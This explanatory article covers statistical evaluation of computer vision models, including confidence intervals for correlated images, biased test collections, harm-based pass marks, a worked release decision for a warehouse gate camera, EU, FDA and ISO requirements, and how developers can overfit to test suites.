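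Before a release, missing a weak slice usually does more harm than rechecking a sound one. A team can therefore use the loose threshold to list suspect slices, then test those on fresh images and apply the correction only to this shorter list.

### Variants of the same photograph

In the example of worst-case accuracy, Model F failed on all 1,000 altered versions of each of 5 photographs and passed on every version of the other 95. The versions of each photograph all passed or all failed together, so the test contains only 100 independent results. An interval of 94.9% to 95.1% for the model's 95% accuracy would be too narrow, because it treats all 100,000 images as independent.

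To get a realistic interval, the tester resamples whole photographs. A program picks 100 photographs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on every version of each. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here is about 90% to 99%. Resampling individual versions instead would make the interval too narrow again.

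If the model made no errors, resampling the test results can't show how uncertain its score is, because every resample also gives 100%. The tester should instead use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate, where n is the number of original photographs, not the number of altered versions. Frames from one drive, or several pictures of one patient, should also count as one.

### Why more images may not help

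All these formulas assume that the tester drew the images at random from those the model will process. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this is rarely true. Most collectors choose categories and fill each one with whatever pictures they can find, and a picture that nobody put online has no chance of being selected. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it has a poor record. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

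They write the expected squared error of a measured accuracy as

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here n is the number of test images, N is the number of possible images, and σ² is the variance of the model's results, which is at most 1/4. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether the collector picked an image and whether the model gets it right. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without random sampling, nobody can calculate ρ from the test set, because that requires knowing how the model does on the images left out.

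In an example from Goldman and Tsotsos, a collector samples half of all possible images, with a correlation of about 0.1 between whether an image is selected and whether the model gets it right. The typical error is then up to five percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100. They conclude that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, a tester would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to get within five points.

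This overstates the case, because the correlation can't stay at 0.1 as the sample shrinks. By Goldman and Tsotsos's own bound, it can't exceed about 0.000003 for a billion images out of 10²⁰. The share of all possible images in the test set is therefore a poor guide to its quality, which depends on how strongly the collection favours images that the model gets right. Suppose a collector is twice as likely to pick an image that the model gets right as one it gets wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will then score about 94.7%, whether the test has a thousand images or a billion. So Goldman and Tsotsos are right that size alone can't correct a biased collection.

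Weighting the results doesn't fully correct for an unrepresentative sample either. The company with the warehouse cameras could correct for the share of night images, but not for having picked unusually clear ones.

Goldman and Tsotsos also ask whether vision testers could borrow accelerated testing from hardware engineering. An engineer runs a part hotter or under a heavier load than normal until it fails, then works out how long it would last in ordinary use. To do this, the engineer must know how the part fails and that the extra stress speeds up the same process. A vision model can fail for many reasons, which may interact, and its developers know few of them. A network may fail in thick fog for a reason that doesn't contribute to its errors on clear days, so testers can't convert its fog results into a clear-day failure rate. The results can still show how the network performs in fog,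 which is all that a corruption test is meant to measure.

The best answer to the broader argument is that a tester can sample at random without listing every possible image, provided some process produces the images that the model will see. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this point and give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, that collection is a fair sample of what the model will see there. The warehouse company could likewise save random frames from its customers' cameras during a trial. The number of possible images then hardly matters, and the ordinary intervals apply.

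Such a sample covers only one place and period. Applying its results to a second hospital assumes that the two hospitals' X-rays are alike, an assumption that failed badly for the tumour images in WILDS. A random sample also can't establish very low failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos quote a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that vehicles meet this limit would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 82 years for 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day. The limit applies to dangerous failures of a vehicle, not to every misread frame, but no set of test photographs is nearly large enough to establish a rate that low.

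Goldman and Tsotsos recommend keeping a model out of safety-critical work until people understand why it makes its decisions. This is stricter than their statistics require. The Swedish breast-screening trial showed a benefit by assigning women at random, without explaining the software. Testers also don't need a random sample to prove that a fault exists. If a detector misses a stop sign in a clear photograph, that is evidence of a fault however the tester found the photograph.

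### Where a pass mark comes from

A pass mark can be based on the harm that each error does. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 patients a year, of whom 200 have a disease, and its doctors decide that the model may miss at most ten of them. The model must then catch at least 95% of cases. By the 3/n rule, the hospital can show this with 60 confirmed cases if the model misses none. If the model misses three, the hospital needs about 155 cases. With one case per 100 patients, a random sample would need about 15,500 patients to include that many. The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could avoid all misses by flagging every patient.

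A pass mark can also be based on human performance. The Thai eye-screening system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and did better than specialists, but it would have failed a pass mark of 95%. For damaged images, experiments can find the point at which people begin to fail, as Hu and colleagues did using images of cars with frost and noise. The comparison is fair only if people and the model see the same images under realistic conditions, and the human score needs a confidence interval too.

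Carmakers can take the human standard from traffic statistics. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. An automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The benchmark is

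distance per collision = distance all vehicles drive in a year / rear-end collisions in a year.

If a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 200,000 such collisions, they average one every 3 million kilometres. The carmaker would need 9 million kilometres of test driving without one false braking to show that its system does no worse. A safety factor of two would double that distance.

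The benchmark is strict in that most false braking doesn't cause a collision, but lenient in that the system can't prevent every rear-end collision. ISO 21448 also accepts other grounds for a limit, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably possible or matching an established system. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace road tests.

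A team that already has a model in use can require the new one to be at least as good, in every slice as well as overall, and can limit negative flips. It should compare the two on the same images. In the earlier example, the new version fixed 400 of 10,000 images and broke 300, a gain of one point. Only those 700 images affect the comparison, and the interval for the gain is

[(400 − 300) ± 1.96 × √(400 + 300)] / 10,000,

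or about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

If a team compares each version only with the previous one and allows it to be one point worse, the score can fall by five points over five updates without any update failing. Keeping the first approved model as a fixed reference prevents this.

### A release decision

In this invented example, a company makes a camera system that stops an automatic warehouse gate from closing on people. The gate also has a pressure-sensitive edge that halts it on contact, so a miss would usually cause a bump, not an injury. The company therefore decides, before any testing, that the system may miss at most 2% of people, and that the upper 95% bound on the miss rate must be below 2% in each of four conditions. It records every crossing at 20 trial sites for a month and counts each crossing once, however many frames show it.

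| Condition | Crossings | Missed | Miss rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Rain or snow by day | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Night, with lamps | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Night, without lamps | 400 | 22 | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| All crossings | 5,000 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

On average, the system passes comfortably. It fails on crossings without lamps, by a margin far too large to attribute to chance. Those crossings are 8% of the total but account for 46% of the misses. The company doesn't need to correct for checking four conditions, because the system has to pass all of them, and each added condition makes it harder for a bad system to pass. It does need to resample by site, because the bounds in the table treat every crossing as independent, even though the same people use the same gates every day.

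Staff watch the 22 recordings and confirm that a person was there each time. The company could delay the release and train on more dark footage, but most of its customers have lit gates, where the system already meets the pass mark. The company decides to release the system for lit gates only.

That requires a definition of "lit". The trial counted any crossing above 10 lux as lit, where lux measures the light falling on a surface. Three of the nine misses under lamps came from the 90 crossings between 10 and 20 lux, where the upper bound on the miss rate is more than 8%. The company therefore sets the limit at 20 lux. Because it chose that figure after seeing the results, it records 700 new night crossings above 20 lux. The system misses five of them, which gives an upper bound of 1.5%.

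The company adds a light sensor, since lamps fail and an instruction in the manual would not be enough. Below 20 lux, the sensor keeps the gate open until a guard closes it, and the company tests the sensor too. At the trial sites, 490 of the 5,000 crossings took place in light below 20 lux, so the gate would stay open at a warehouse with no guard at night. The company tells such customers not to buy the system until a retrained version passes in the dark.

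Narrowing the conditions of use works here because a sensor can recognise the weak slice and a person can take over. It would work poorly for a skin classifier that fails on darker skin, because the clinic would have to turn those patients away or give them a different service. It would also do little for a car that meets sun glare halfway round a bend. In both cases the developer has to fix the model or hold back the release.

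### What official rules require

In the EU's AI Act, *Article 15* (European Commission) requires systems in the legal category "high-risk" to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives. Providers must declare that level and the measures they used in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, an introductory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, links the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Article 9* (European Commission) requires providers to test the systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose. Neither article gives a number, so the provider has to choose the pass mark and defend it.

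These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which are built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin. Those standards may make "appropriate" more precise.

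The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is non-binding draft guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

The FDA draft is far more specific about testing than the EU articles. It recommends a confidence interval for every performance figure, and separate results by sex, age, race, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, including camera brand. Test images should generally come from different sites than the training images, and three geographically diverse US sites may be enough. Developers should set success criteria beforehand, justify them on clinical grounds and plan for multiple comparisons. If a developer makes a specific claim about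 a subgroup, the test needs enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically, but otherwise a reasonable number is enough.

Under the draft, the developer still sets the pass mark, though FDA reviewers can reject the justification for it, and poor results in one group may narrow the population for which a device is suitable. The rules are less settled for devices that use generative AI, which could include vision-language models. The FDA (2026) asked in August for public comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale.

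In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2024). It adds to ISO 21448 and to ISO 26262, which deals with electrical and electronic malfunctions. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer derives requirements for the AI from the system's functions, the inputs it should handle and the weaknesses that appear in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that the carmaker has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this properly for cars that drive themselves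 but may ask the driver to take over. So the developer again sets the pass mark, with no agreed way to calculate it for these cars.

### Tuning to the test

A test suite loses value as developers use it to choose and improve models. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that are all 90% accurate and tests each on the same 200 images. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would typically score about 94% by luck. Real versions fail on many of the same images, so the gain would be smaller. This effect is much smaller on large test sets, which helps explain why Recht and colleagues found little sign of inflated scores after almost a decade of tuning on ImageNet.

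Training on pictures that resemble the test does more damage to the test's value. Suppose all 500 photographs in the stop-sign company's sticker test use the same six sticker designs. The company adds those designs to its training pictures, and the detector's score rises from 81% to 98%. On 500 photographs with new designs, it scores 86%. The detector has improved much more on those six designs than on stickers in general, and the original test now overstates its performance on new designs by 12 points.

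To find such a gap, a company needs a test that its developers have never seen. Separate staff collect the images, run each candidate and report only whether it passed. The FDA draft similarly recommends that developers keep test data apart from development and hide it from the people building the model, to prevent "opportunistic tweaking". It also recommends recording any differences between the version tested and the version released.

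Developers learn something about a hidden test even if they are told only whether a model passed, and a team that submits enough versions may eventually pass by luck. The staff who run the test should therefore limit the number of attempts and record all of them. However, developers can't repair a failure they aren't allowed to see, so a company can keep an open suite for daily work and a hidden one for release decisions. When a candidate fails the hidden test, the staff can move some of the failed images to the open suite and replace them in the hidden test with new ones.

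Replacing test images makes scores harder to compare over time, because even a careful copy of a test can be harder than the original, as ImageNetV2 probably was. After each replacement, the company should also run the model already in use on the new images. If both models' scores drop by five points, the new images are probably harder. If only the new model's score drops, its developers have probably tuned it to the old images.

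A model's web training data may also include images from a public test. The company can avoid this problem by testing with photographs that it took after training ended and has never put online.
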